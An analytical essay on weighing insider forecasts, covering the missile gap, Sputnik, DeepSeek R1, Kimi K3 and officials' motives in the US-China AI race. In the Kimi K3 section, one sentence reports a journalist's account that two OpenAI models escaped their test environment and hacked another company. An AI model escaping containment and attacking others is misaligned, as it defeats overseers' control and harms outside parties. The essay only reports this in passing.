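The Army and the Air Force were arguing about a quantity that neither of them stated, the chance that American intelligence would find a launch complex if one existed. Call this detection rate d, and suppose that it is the same for every complex and that the agencies find or miss each one independently. If there are n complexes, the probability of finding none is

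P(none found) = (1 − d)^n.

If d, the chance that the search finds any given complex, is 30 percent, the search finds nothing 49 percent of the time when there are 2 complexes (0.7²) and 1.4 percent of the time when there are 12 (0.7¹²), about the middle of the CIA's range. An empty search is then about 35 times as likely with the small force as with the large one. If d is 5 percent, the search finds nothing 90 percent of the time with the small force and 54 percent with the large one, so an empty search is only 1.7 times as likely with the small force. The Army's view that the missile was huge and tied to the railways suggests a high d, while the Air Force's view that the Soviet Union was secretive suggests a low one.

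The conclusion also depends on the analyst's prior. The next table gives the probability that two analysts should assign to a small force after an empty search. One initially thought the small and large forces equally likely, and the other initially gave the small force a 10 percent chance.

| Belief before the search | Detection rate 30% | Detection rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% that the force is small | 97% | 63% |
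| 10% that the force is small | 80% | 16% |

The rates and priors here are illustrative, but they show how agencies that accepted the same report could finish 80 points apart. They also show that the detection rate would have been worth arguing about. Agreeing on a high rate cuts the difference between the two analysts in the left-hand column from 40 points to 17, while agreeing on a low rate does not reduce it.

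Finding a single site can even count in opposite directions. The CIA believed that Plesetsk, in the northwest, was an operational site, while the Army and Navy classed it only as possible. The probability of finding exactly one of n complexes is

P(one found) = n × d × (1 − d)^(n−1).

If searchers had a 30 percent chance of finding any given complex, finding exactly one would be about six times as likely with 2 complexes as with 12. If they had a 5 percent chance, it would be 3.6 times as likely with 12 as with 2, because they would probably have missed both complexes in a small force. An Air Force officer who took Plesetsk as a sign of many more complexes and an Army officer who took it as a sign of very few could both have been reasoning correctly from the detection rates they assumed.

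The assumption that the agencies found or missed each complex independently favors the Army. Soviet secrecy might have defeated the search everywhere at once. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance of that, and otherwise a detection rate of 30 percent. The empty search is then likelier with the small force by a factor of

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.49) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.014) ≈ 4.8,

where it had been 35. This is the best case for the Air Force. A modest chance of a single cause that would hide everything removes most of the weight of a hundred fruitless checks.

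The agencies had some evidence on the detection rate at the time. They had found that they usually needed one year, and sometimes two, to judge the size of a large Soviet construction program after it began. ICBM sites took 18 to 24 months to build. If the Soviets had begun many sites in 1958 and 1959, clear signs should have appeared by mid-1961. That suggests a detection rate well above 5 percent, at least for old sites, but it is weak evidence about sites begun in the previous year.

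### Where the 500 came from

Bird and Bird also reprint a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, who traces the belief in a huge Soviet force to an earlier scare about bombers. In July 1955, American air attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bison bombers, which might have had the range to reach the United States. The Air Force assumed that the Soviets had about twice as many and that their factory built them in batches of ten. It projected about 500 by the early 1960s, roughly the number the Soviets would need to destroy the American targets it believed they had in mind.

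CIA economists checked the Air Force's figure against photographs of the numbers on the planes' tails. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory worked in batches of five, and that the Air Force's figure was about double what it should have been.

This was negative evidence too, and its strength depended on how many planes had been photographed. If the batches had really been ten, a plane photographed at random would have had an even chance of carrying one of the missing numbers. The chance that three such planes would all carry low numbers is 1 in 8, which proves little, but for ten planes it is about 1 in 1,000. The Air Force objected, sensibly in principle, that the sample was too small. It had more trouble with the air show. At the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*,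 a 2011 forum, the historian Timothy Naftali said that the Soviets had flown the same planes past several times. Kaplan's chapter calls this an unconfirmed theory.

When the Soviets tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik in 1957, the agencies dropped the bomber projection. In Kaplan's account, they kept the number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". A footnote in the 1957 estimate fits this account. In it, 500 missiles is an "arbitrarily defined" threshold for a substantial force, so the number did not come from evidence about missile factories. The CIA economists had disproved the bomber projection but did not question the belief behind it, that the Soviets were building toward a first strike. Kaplan said at the forum that this belief also made CIA analysts reluctant to accept low missile counts, since a country with a few dozen missiles couldn't be planning a first strike.

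Soviet records opened since then suggest different aims. According to Naftali, they show that the country's leaders feared an American attack. In late 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, decided to cut military spending, put what remained into missiles that would take years to develop, and hide the weakness by boasting. The historian John Prados added at the forum that the Soviets had a spy on the staff of the Joint Chiefs who could read the American estimates, so Khrushchev could have learned how well the bluff was working.

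### How British analysts did with similar evidence

British estimates of Soviet ICBMs were more accurate than American ones, although both countries worked from very similar, perhaps identical, raw intelligence. Differences in evidence therefore can't explain much of the difference in accuracy, and the better explanation is that British analysts made different assumptions about the Soviets. In 1958 the head of Britain's Joint Intelligence Bureau wrote that there was hardly any evidence of how Soviet leaders thought or would act. An analyst who believes that has little reason to predict hundreds of launchers from supposed Soviet ambitions.

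The British had also differed from the Americans over bombers. In 1956 they expected the Soviet long-range air force to have 200 bombers by mid-1957, while the Americans expected 350. For mid-1958 the British estimate was 400 and the American estimate 600.

British estimates of the Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles that could reach Britain, though, were relatively weak for most of the period. American estimates were better. In June 1961 the American agencies estimated about as many medium-range launchers as they did in September, when they had much firmer information and settled on 250 to 300. British success on ICBMs is more likely to have come from assumptions that suited that program but not the shorter-range one than from greater skill at reading evidence, which should have put the British ahead on both kinds of missile. Both countries' analysts were also slow to change an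 estimate once they had made it. A forecaster who finds that an insider judged one technology well shouldn't assume that the same habits of thought will work on another.

### How the estimates reached the 1960 campaign

The estimates were secret, and according to Stoertz the agencies did not compare Soviet forces with American ones. Politicians and officials disclosed the estimates and made the comparison. In 1957 the United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Compared with a possible 500 Soviet missiles, that looked like a coming disaster.

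In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told senators that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. A year later his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, called CIA Director Allen Dulles to a closed hearing on January 29, 1960, to explain why "the yardstick" had changed. Dulles answered that the new method was only part of the reason and that analysts also had better evidence about Soviet planning. The new method accounted for some of the drop in the estimate from 500 missiles to between 140 and 200, but the slow pace of Soviet testing would have lowered the estimate anyway.

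The Air Force's view reached the Senate by another route. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the Soviets had tested many more ICBMs than the six the CIA had counted. Symington, a Democrat who had been secretary of the Air Force, took Lanphier to see Dulles that August. The agencies were surer of the number of tests than of any other part of the evidence, so Lanphier was challenging the CIA on its strongest point.

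John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap for the Senate in 1958 and for president in 1960. "We are losing the satellite missile race with the Soviet Union," he said. He also said he wanted to avoid disputes over dates and numbers, and that when uncertain the country should err on the side of security. This is an argument for preparing for the high end of a range of estimates, which can be sound even if the high end is improbable. But voters could easily take it as a claim that the Soviets were ahead.

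Kennedy received official briefings as a nominee, and the standing estimate in the autumn of 1960 was the one with three programs. The NSA analyst later defended him, saying he had only reflected the intelligence estimates of the time. That is fair about the middle of the range, since even the Army and Navy's program put the Soviets at 200 launchers by 1963. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* draws the broader lesson that people with a political purpose can stress either the highest or the lowest number in an honest range. A forecaster learns more from the full range than from an insider who quotes one end of it.

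### What settled the question

American intelligence first looked for the launch sites from the air. U-2 spy planes photographed the test ranges but not most of the areas where the Soviets might put missiles, and President Eisenhower stopped the flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months during the controversy. On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected sites that included Plesetsk, and the flights ended.

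In August 1960 the first fully successful satellite of the Corona program returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. A second mission that December photographed Plesetsk. By the summer of 1961 better pictures had allowed analysts to identify two complexes, both for a new missile. The agencies now judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs.

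In the earlier calculation, the satellites raised the detection rate. If it rose to 50 percent, a search that found no working complexes would be about 1,000 times more likely with 2 complexes than with 12. The photographs also tested the old list of suspected sites. Analysts had already suspected three of the five complexes that were confirmed or possible in September 1961, but many other places on the list had no missiles. Without satellites, analysts had been fairly good at suspecting real sites, but they had suspected so many others that a suspicion was only weak evidence of missiles.

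Evidence from the Tyuratam test range explained why there were so few launchers. In October 1960 Moscow Radio announced that the commander of the Soviet missile forces had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed a burst of flights into Tyuratam at the same time, followed by three months without a launch. They gradually worked out that a new type of missile had exploded there, killing him and many others. Launches in February and March 1961 confirmed that the missile was new. Because the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, every earlier estimate had assumed that they would deploy it widely. Its successor was smaller and could be kept fueled, which suggested that they had been waiting for something better.

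Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, also told American and British officers in April 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. He said that Khrushchev wanted to seem to have a large ICBM force but had almost none, though the Soviets would eventually have many missiles. Reports along these lines appear only in a footnote to the June 1961 estimate, and the CIA director's figure stayed at 50 to 100. This was one man's account of what senior officers were saying, and the agencies had known him for less than a year. It did not outweigh their four years of expecting a large force. Inlow looked again at the older evidence and concluded that it "really hadn't been much".

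Within three months the agencies had lowered their estimate. Cabell (1961), then acting director of the CIA, told the White House in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* that 50 to 100 working launch pads was "probably too high". The panel of engineers met again in September and estimated no more than 25. On September 21 the agencies adopted an estimate of 10 to 25, and four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap, reported the cut in the *Washington Post*.

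The Air Force lowered its estimate from at least 120 to about 50 but would not go lower. It argued that because the Soviets had their first missile early and it had tested well, they must have deployed "substantial" numbers. It was right about the missile, which was powerful and reliable enough to go on launching Soviet spacecraft. But the Air Force could not tell from good tests whether Soviet leaders had chosen to build many. According to a later estimate published by the State Department, they deployed it on four launchers at a single complex.

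## How far one event should move the estimate: Sputnik and DeepSeek

The missile estimates came down over four years as evidence accumulated, but a single event can change minds much faster. On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans with good access to the facts soon reached opposite conclusions. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, said on television that the country had lost a battle "more important and greater than Pearl Harbor" (Rigden 2007, *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*). Charles Wilson, who had just retired as defense secretary, called the satellite "a nice technical trick" (Time, *The Race to Come*). On October 9 President Eisenhower told reporters that it did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota" (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1957).

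How far an event should move an estimate depends on how likely it was under each hypothesis, so an impressive event is not always informative.

### What the agencies had expected

US intelligence agencies had expected a Soviet satellite. In December 1955 they judged that the Soviets could orbit a simple one by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do it that year. Allen Dulles said the launch was no surprise, according to the National Security Council (1957) minutes for October 10. But he remembered the forecast as any time after November 1957, which would have made Sputnik a month early.

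The agencies had said only that the Soviets were able to launch a satellite, without predicting that they would. CIA reviewers admitted this the next year, though the agency was proud of the estimate. CIA officers also disagreed about the evidence. Eloise Page, whose unit collected reports on Soviet science, recalled decades later that the reports had pointed to a launch between September 20 and October 4. The colonel who could have circulated this refused because it came from Soviet sources, whom he never believed. She bet him a case of champagne and won. Her memory may have sharpened the story, since the earliest surviving report that mentions September or October was written in July.

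Officials also knew why the Soviets were likely to be first. They had built their satellite program into their missile program and wanted to win. Eisenhower had kept the American satellite program separate from the missile program, as a scientific project without top priority. He said publicly that merging the two could already have put an American satellite in orbit.

### Working out the update

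Take the hypothesis that the Soviets were ahead of the United States in military technology as a whole, and suppose that two people each gave it a 20 percent chance before the launch. The first is an official who knew about the two satellite programs. This official thought a Soviet satellite would probably come first in either case, with a chance of 80 percent if the Soviets were ahead and 60 percent if they were not. By Bayes' rule, the official's probability that the Soviets were ahead should become

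0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.25.

The second is a newspaper reader who thought of the Soviet Union as backward and gave a backward country only a 5 percent chance of getting there first. For this reader the result is

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.80.

The numbers are invented, but they show how the same launch could move one person by five points and another by sixty, even if both calculate correctly. The reader's weak assumption is the 5 percent, which should rise toward the official's 60 percent once the reader learns that Washington had not been racing. Most of the reader's alarm should then go away.

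A forecaster should not change an estimate in proportion to an insider's shock, because the shock depends on what the insider had expected, and that expectation may have been badly informed. The forecaster should check an insider's calm in the same way, since people may stay calm because they expected the event or because no event would change their minds. Eisenhower passes this check fairly well, since he named the missing evidence. He said that nobody could judge the usefulness of Soviet missiles in war without knowing how accurate they were.

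Some people who knew Sputnik was coming were still alarmed by it. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said in October 1957 that the CIA had kept him informed about Soviet rockets and the coming satellite. Yet a NASA history of the period quotes him as saying that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon" beyond a doubt, a conclusion the satellite could not support.

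Several such events would deserve more weight than one. At the council meeting Arthur Larson, an Eisenhower adviser, worried about what would happen if the United States kept losing to the Russians. Eisenhower said he could hardly disagree if the Soviets were to win every time. Five launches as informative as the first would raise the official's estimate from 20 percent to about 51 percent, but only if they were independent, which five launches of the same rocket would not be.

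### What the launch did and did not show

The official's 25 percent applies to only one question. The launch should have affected estimates for other questions very differently, as these illustrative figures show for a forecaster who starts at 20 percent on each.

| Hypothesis | Chance of Sputnik if true | Chance if false | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Soviets have a rocket powerful enough for an ICBM | 60% | 1% | 94% |
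| They are ahead in military technology as a whole | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| They will deploy hundreds of ICBMs within four years | 70% | 70% | 20% |

Sputnik came close to settling how powerful the Soviet rocket was. It weighed 184 pounds, and a reporter told Eisenhower that the weight seemed to impress scientists most. Eisenhower wasn't sure the weight was right. He told the council that, according to a senior Soviet scientist, someone had put a decimal point in the wrong place, though his colleagues did not seem to doubt the figure. An 18-pound satellite would have been much weaker evidence of thrust. On November 3 the Soviets launched Sputnik II with a payload of 1,118 pounds, which removed the doubt. Both launches used the same type of rocket, and the first had used little of its capacity, so the sixfold increase in weight does not mean that Soviet rocketry had improved that much in a month.

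Insiders did change their minds about this part of the evidence. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told the council that Soviet skill in long-range rocketry was "even more advanced" than Americans had thought, although they had always believed the Soviets could orbit a satellite. He did not say which detail had surprised him, but it was most likely the weight, because the agencies had expected something small. A careful observer would have updated mainly on the rocket's unexpected size, since the launch itself was expected.

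Sputnik gave little evidence of how accurate Soviet missiles were. An ICBM has to bring its warhead back through the atmosphere and land it near a target, while launching a satellite requires neither. In August the Soviets had announced that a test ICBM landed in its target area, but Eisenhower pointed out that a target area can be any size. Sputnik also couldn't show how many missiles Soviet factories were making, which the agencies misjudged for the next four years. Quarles warned the Cabinet on October 18 against judging the two countries' relative military strength from the satellite alone, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower Administration Reviews the U.S. Satellite Program*.

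### Reasons for calm that officials could not give

Eisenhower's public explanation persuaded few people, and NASA's history reports that many took it as a sign that he was out of touch. He had better reasons that he could not give in public.

The first concerned spying. In 1957 it was not settled whether a satellite could legally pass over another country, and Washington wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. On October 8 Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", by establishing freedom of space, and Eisenhower responded by asking about a reconnaissance satellite. Two days later Quarles told the council that Sputnik had flown over practically every nation without protest. Between those meetings, on October 9, a reporter asked Eisenhower about Sputnik's significance for surveillance, and he replied that useful pictures of the earth were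 "a long ways off". The first fully successful American spy satellite flew less than three years later. Eisenhower may have believed what he said, but he could hardly have told reporters about his question to Quarles.

Eisenhower also had photographs of Soviet test sites from U-2 spy planes, which suggested that the Soviets were not far ahead in developing an ICBM. In November Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could take such pictures, but he declined. The photographs were good evidence about testing, though not about deployment.

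American missile tests were secret too. At the council meeting Robert Cutler, an Eisenhower aide, suggested that they might have announced the launch of an American missile with a range of 3,500 miles. By the end of the month, Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee had found that the warhead for the Soviet ICBM probably had a defect. Its chairman, the physicist I. I. Rabi, presents the finding in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957). The committee wanted to develop a defense against the missile at once and to consider stopping nuclear tests before the Soviets could correct the defect. Announcing the finding to reassure the public would have told the Soviets what to fix.

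A forecaster in 1957 could not have seen the evidence behind Eisenhower's calm about Sputnik, and would have had to decide how much weight to give the calm alone. It deserved some weight, because Eisenhower had unusual access to information and a military career behind him. But a president without such evidence would have sounded much the same, so it would have been a mistake to treat his confidence as if it were the evidence itself.

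Some of the officials' actions were public, and they give some evidence of what the officials believed. On October 8 Eisenhower asked that the Army prepare a rocket as a second way of launching a satellite, and Time reported that he had ordered an urgent review of the missile program. This fits his admission that the Soviets might have gained a psychological advantage, but it does not show that he secretly thought the country was in danger.

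### Where the countries stood and where they were heading

On October 15 Eisenhower asked the Science Advisory Committee whether the Soviets were outdistancing American science. Rabi answered that the United States still had some advantages, but that the Soviets had "picked up tremendous momentum" and could pass the United States unless it took vigorous action. His answer covers both the current level and the trend, and several of the apparently conflicting verdicts of that autumn divide in the same way.

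| Speaker | Current position | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Stuart Symington, October 13 | The Soviets have no working ICBM | They will have one in two or three years |
| Rabi, October 15 | The US has some advantages | The Soviets could pass it |
| Security Resources Panel, November 7 | The Soviets are probably ahead in developing ICBMs | The threat may become critical in 1959 or early 1960 |
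| Robert Lovett, former defense secretary, November 7 | "Nothing too desperate" | The need to act is urgent |

Eisenhower's "not one iota" referred to the current position, so he and Rabi could both be right. Even Symington, a leading critic of the administration, agreed with it on that point, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Ike Scientists Plan Discussions on Missiles* (1957). Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet Union lagged significantly in both warheads and missiles at the time of Sputnik. If he was telling the truth, the battle Teller said the United States had lost was over prestige.

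One launch is also poor evidence of a trend, because identifying a trend requires measurements from at least two dates. Rabi was drawing on a wider knowledge of Soviet science, and he compared Soviet progress with the 20 to 30 years America took to catch up with Europe and leave it behind. The Security Resources Panel was considering a much shorter period.

The Security Resources Panel's report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), became known as the Gaither report, after the panel's first chairman. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* dates the decision to commission the study to April 1957, six months before Sputnik, though people often describe the report as a reaction to the launch. More than ninety people took part, and some saw sensitive intelligence. Jerome Wiesner, whose own panel would dismiss the cybernetics scare five years later, sat on the steering committee.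 The report warned that by 1959 American bombers might be "almost completely vulnerable" to a Soviet missile attack, and called for raising the planned first force of ICBMs from 80 to 600.

Much of the panel's case rested on growth. It put Soviet national output at a little over a third of America's and growing half again as fast. If the American economy grew by 4 percent a year and the Soviet one by 6, output would become equal in

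ln 3 / ln(1.06 / 1.04) ≈ 58 years.

The panel did not expect equality soon either. It worried because the Soviets put so much of their smaller output into arms and heavy industry that they already spent about as much on these as the Americans did, roughly $57 billion a year. It calculated that Soviet military spending could be double America's after another decade if the Soviets kept up the pace of the 1950s and American spending did not rise.

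The 1959 date came instead from the intelligence agencies' estimates of Soviet missiles. The panel could question officials but had no separate way of counting missiles, so its alarm did not independently confirm theirs. The agencies' estimates proved far too high, and the forecast of a critical period in 1959 was wrong too.

Rabi's warning is harder to score, because he said the Soviets could pass the United States *unless* it acted, and it did act. Within weeks Eisenhower had a full-time science adviser, as Rabi had urged, and an American satellite was in orbit by the end of January 1958. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), when the panel presented its report, Eisenhower said the country must avoid both panic and complacency, and that Sputnik had perhaps been helpful. Forecasters who record such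 warnings should record the condition too, or they will count a successful warning as a false alarm.

### DeepSeek's R1 and the cost curve

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. The American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and Nvidia's share price fell about 17 percent. Many people concluded that a Chinese company had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions.

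Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, replied that the low cost was roughly what anyone following the field should have expected. The $6 million was DeepSeek's reported cost of the final training of V3, the model from which it made R1. Amodei compared V3 with the American models of about a year earlier. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also somewhat weaker than those American models, which he treated as worth another factor of two. An ordinary rate of progress would therefore have made V3 about

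4 × 2 = 8 times

cheaper. His own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million to $50 million, V3 was five to eight times cheaper, which is at or below the trend. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older for a good deal less money. The new and important fact, in his view, was that the first company to demonstrate the expected saving was Chinese.

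Amodei thought someone was almost certain to make a cheap model of that quality by then, whichever country was ahead. He had been less sure that a Chinese company would do it first. By Bayes' rule, the event should therefore change estimates of how capable Chinese developers are, but hardly affect estimates of what AI costs.

DeepSeek had also published V3 a month before R1. In Amodei's account, V3 contained the real innovations, while R1 added, probably at little extra cost, a second stage of training that OpenAI had already shown to work. Anyone who had taken V3 into account had little more to learn from R1 in January. Amodei suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because it was the first model to show users its reasoning. Investors reacted on the day the news reached them, a month after most of the evidence had come out.

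Amodei's argument has weak points. The fourfold rate was a guess, and a 2020 paper by his own team had put the gain from better methods at about 1.68-fold a year. At that rate, the expected saving would have been only 3.4-fold, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend. He thought that progress had sped up since then and that the old figure left out better hardware. This is plausible, but outsiders could not easily check it. On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* raised R1-Zero, a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained without human-written examples of reasoning. The team behind the ARC-AGI tests considered it much more important than R1. One commenter asked whether the big laboratories already knew this method would work or whether Amodei was playing it down, a question that only someone with access to the laboratories' unpublished research could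 answer.

He also wrote after the event. In an interview with ChinaTalk he said that the alarm came from people who had not been following the technology closely. That is probably true of many investors. But almost anything can look predictable afterwards, and the agencies' forecast of a Soviet satellite is better evidence of foresight because they wrote it down months before the launch. A forecaster can ask any insider who claims to have expected an event for a prediction dated before it.

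Later releases mostly support Amodei on where China stood. On Arena, the best American model's lead grew from 5 points over R1 to 39 over the best Chinese model about a year later. If R1 had marked a leap to equality, the Chinese models after it should have stayed level with the American ones. The Commerce Department's testers put DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, about eight months behind, within the range Amodei had given for V3. But that lag had not grown much, which should have surprised anyone who expected export controls to leave Chinese developers steadily further behind.

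### Kimi K3 and the second shock

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Alibaba released a strong new model within days. Chow reported from Washington that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" for the first time. In late 2022, some experts had put the lead at three years or more. Anyone who still believed that in July 2026 had a lot to revise, but most of the revision was overdue because R1 had already made a three-year lead untenable.

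In Bennett and Hudgins, *Breakthroughs in Chinese AI models threaten U.S. lead in tech race*, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar explains that the new models alarmed people because they were nearly as good as the American ones and much cheaper, when American companies were desperate to cut their AI bills. Some, such as Airbnb, already used Chinese models. The White House was considering trade blacklists. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had raised the alarm about the Chinese models, while others in Silicon Valley wanted American companies to release open models of their own to compete. Ramkumar also said that two OpenAI models had just escaped from their test environment and hacked another company, and that the Chinese models were almost able to do the same. British and American government testers found K3 far behind the best American models at hacking, so the alarm about hacking probably went too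 far.

How far K3 should have moved an estimate of the lag in general ability depends on how much more likely such a release was if Chinese companies had drawn level than if they remained a few months behind. A company that stays a few months behind still releases strong models regularly. If a release as strong as K3 had a 90 percent chance that summer if China had drawn level and a 70 percent chance if it had not, a forecaster who gave equality a 20 percent chance should have moved to about 24 percent.

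Later results were consistent with a small update. K3 slipped down Artificial Analysis' general index within two months as American companies released better models. By Artificial Analysis' scores, Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, was about two months behind when its parameters came out in November, almost the same lag as DeepSeek V4 Pro's in the spring. K3 was stronger evidence about adoption, since a cheap model can win customers without being the best.

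A different release could justify a much larger update. Suppose a Chinese model became the first from any country to reach some new score on an index the forecaster had chosen in advance. If that had a 30 percent chance of happening in a given half-year with the two countries level, and a 2 percent chance with China a few months behind, it would raise the same forecaster's estimate that the countries are level from 20 percent to 79 percent.

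## Ask what the verdict does for the person giving it

An insider who gives an opinion may want something from the people listening, whereas a model release is the same evidence no matter who talks about it. In October 2021, two officials who ran software for the American armed forces gave opposite verdicts on China within days of each other, and each had a reason to want people to believe him.

Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, announced his resignation in September 2021 after holding the job since 2019. The next month he told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and added, "Right now, it's already a done deal." When a reporter asked Raj Iyer, the Army's chief information officer, about the claim at an Army conference, Iyer replied, "It's absolutely not true," according to Breaking Defense's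 *‘Absolutely Not True’*.

### What the two men argued

Chaillan's case was mostly about how the Pentagon works. The War Zone's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race* reports his view that China's much larger population left the United States no chance unless it became quicker and more efficient. He complained that the Pentagon instead put majors and lieutenant colonels with no background in the field in charge of computing systems for millions of users. He also said that Google was unwilling to work for the military while Chinese companies worked readily with their government, and that debates about AI ethics slowed the Americans further. He told The Washington Times (2021) that technology workers who shunned the military "don't see the classified stuff we see", but outsiders could not check that part of his case.

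Iyer based his argument on the country's resources. He said the Pentagon worked closely with industry and with allies who shared intelligence, while the Chinese were "operating in a vacuum" and relied on cyberattacks. Counting the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, the rest of the government and its industrial partners, he said, "we have the best AI technology." He conceded that the Chinese did very well at using AI to control people.

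Chaillan and Iyer were partly answering different questions. Chaillan was judging how fast a military puts software to use, and Iyer the quality of everything the country could draw on. Both could have been right if the United States had better technology but a slower bureaucracy.

Many headlines, such as DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021), went further than Chaillan did. He corrected them in a LinkedIn post, quoted in Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer*, writing that he had never said the US had lost, only that it would have no chance in 15 years if it did not wake up. But he also insisted that China was leading in AI and cyber "NOW". So he softened his forecast, which nobody could test until about 2036, and kept his claim about the present, the one Iyer had denied.

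### What each stood to gain

Chaillan had just lost a dispute over funding. In a resignation memo obtained by FCW (*Air Force chief software officer to resign*, 2021), he complained that his office had no funding that year or the next. MeriTalk reports that one of his main reasons for leaving was that the Pentagon had failed to find $20 million for a first version of a data system to connect the armed services. If China was ahead because the Pentagon was slow with software, the remedy was the kind of work his office did. He also wanted the government to require DevSecOps, the method he had promoted there, which builds security checks into frequent software releases. Verdict found that his LinkedIn profile listed him as founder and chief technology officer of Prevent Breach, a company that sold cybersecurity to federal agencies. A warning that some agencies' defenses were at "kindergarten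 level" could bring such a company customers.

There is also good evidence that he meant it. He gave up a senior post, and he told Nextgov (*The Air Force's First Software Chief Stepped Down*, 2021) that he had raised the alarm internally for three years and was now getting death threats. Two days after its first report, The Washington Times (2021) wrote that the secretary of the Air Force had invited him to talk and that he had agreed to advise the government without pay.

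According to the U.S. Army's *Army, DoD leaders bid farewell to CIO*, Iyer led more than 15,000 information technology professionals, so agreeing with Chaillan would have meant conceding that his own organization was failing. The two were also rivals, and their argument about China had become one about whose cloud the Pentagon should use. Chaillan accused Iyer of ending the Army's partnership in an Air Force cloud service to build a separate Army one, and called on him to resign.

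Both men later moved into companies that sell to governments. Iyer had come to the Army from the consulting firm Deloitte. He left in February 2023 and weeks later became global head of public sector at the software company ServiceNow, according to Federal Times' *Former Army CIO joins ServiceNow as global head of public sector* (2023). That year Chaillan founded Ask Sage, which gives government staff access to several developers' AI models. The Army became a customer under a five-year, $49 million contract. In November 2025 the defense contractor BigBear.ai agreed to buy Ask Sage for $250 million. Virginia Business reports that BigBear.ai has completed the purchase, and that the plan was for Chaillan to become its chief technology officer.

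Twenty-nine days after BigBear.ai announced the deal, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a free service that did much the same thing. Koppelman and Spendley report in *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?* that when the Pentagon added ChatGPT to the service in February 2026, Chaillan called the move "beyond stupid, wasteful and moronic". He argued that users had to start again each time they switched models, a real drawback that Ask Sage was designed to avoid. In 2021 he had attacked the Pentagon for moving too slowly, and now it had moved quickly and adopted a rival product. Koppelman and Spendley have an interest too, since an investment fund tied to their publisher had bet on BigBear.ai's shares falling. But they quote public posts and contracts that readers can check.

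These later jobs are weak evidence of motives in 2021, when neither Ask Sage nor ChatGPT existed. Iyer's claim about technology has held up well for AI models, where American developers have stayed ahead. Chaillan's complaint about how slowly the Pentagon adopts software may still have been fair, even if China was not ahead.

### What institutions gain

During the missile gap debate, the armed services' estimates of Soviet missiles suited their budget interests. The Air Force flew the bombers and was deploying the Atlas missile, so a large Soviet force was an argument for giving it more money. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for the same funds, gave the low estimates. Today's verdicts on who leads in AI and chips also tend to fit the policy the speaker is defending.

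| Speaker | Verdict | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler, June 2025 | Huawei can make at most 200,000 AI chips this year | Keeping export controls |
| David Sacks, June 2025 | Chinese models are 3–6 months behind | Fewer rules for American AI companies |
| Jensen Huang, September 2025 | China is "nanoseconds" behind in chipmaking | Selling chips to China |
| White House officials, December 2025 | Huawei could make a few million AI chips in 2026 | Selling China Nvidia's H200 |
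| Scott Bessent, May 2026 | The US holds the lead | Talks with China on AI safety |

The two estimates of Huawei's output came from the same administration, six months apart. The low one supported the controls Kessler ran, and the high one supported a sale the president had already decided on. The officials did not necessarily make up either figure, since they counted different things. An official who wants to support a policy will usually find an honest way of counting that does so.

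Sacks gave his estimate while arguing against state laws on AI and limits on chip exports. PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun* reports that he feared heavy regulation would end up "crippling this wonderful progress", and that refusing chips to the United Arab Emirates would push it toward China. Both mistakes would be damaging in a close race. The administration had scrapped a rule limiting foreign sales of advanced chips the month before, so his estimate also helped justify that decision.

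Huang had opposed that rule. His argument for selling to China is sound if Chinese companies can make comparable chips themselves, because under a ban Nvidia would lose its sales there and China would lose little computing power. The forecaster should therefore focus on checking whether they can, which is a question about Chinese factories and not about Huang.

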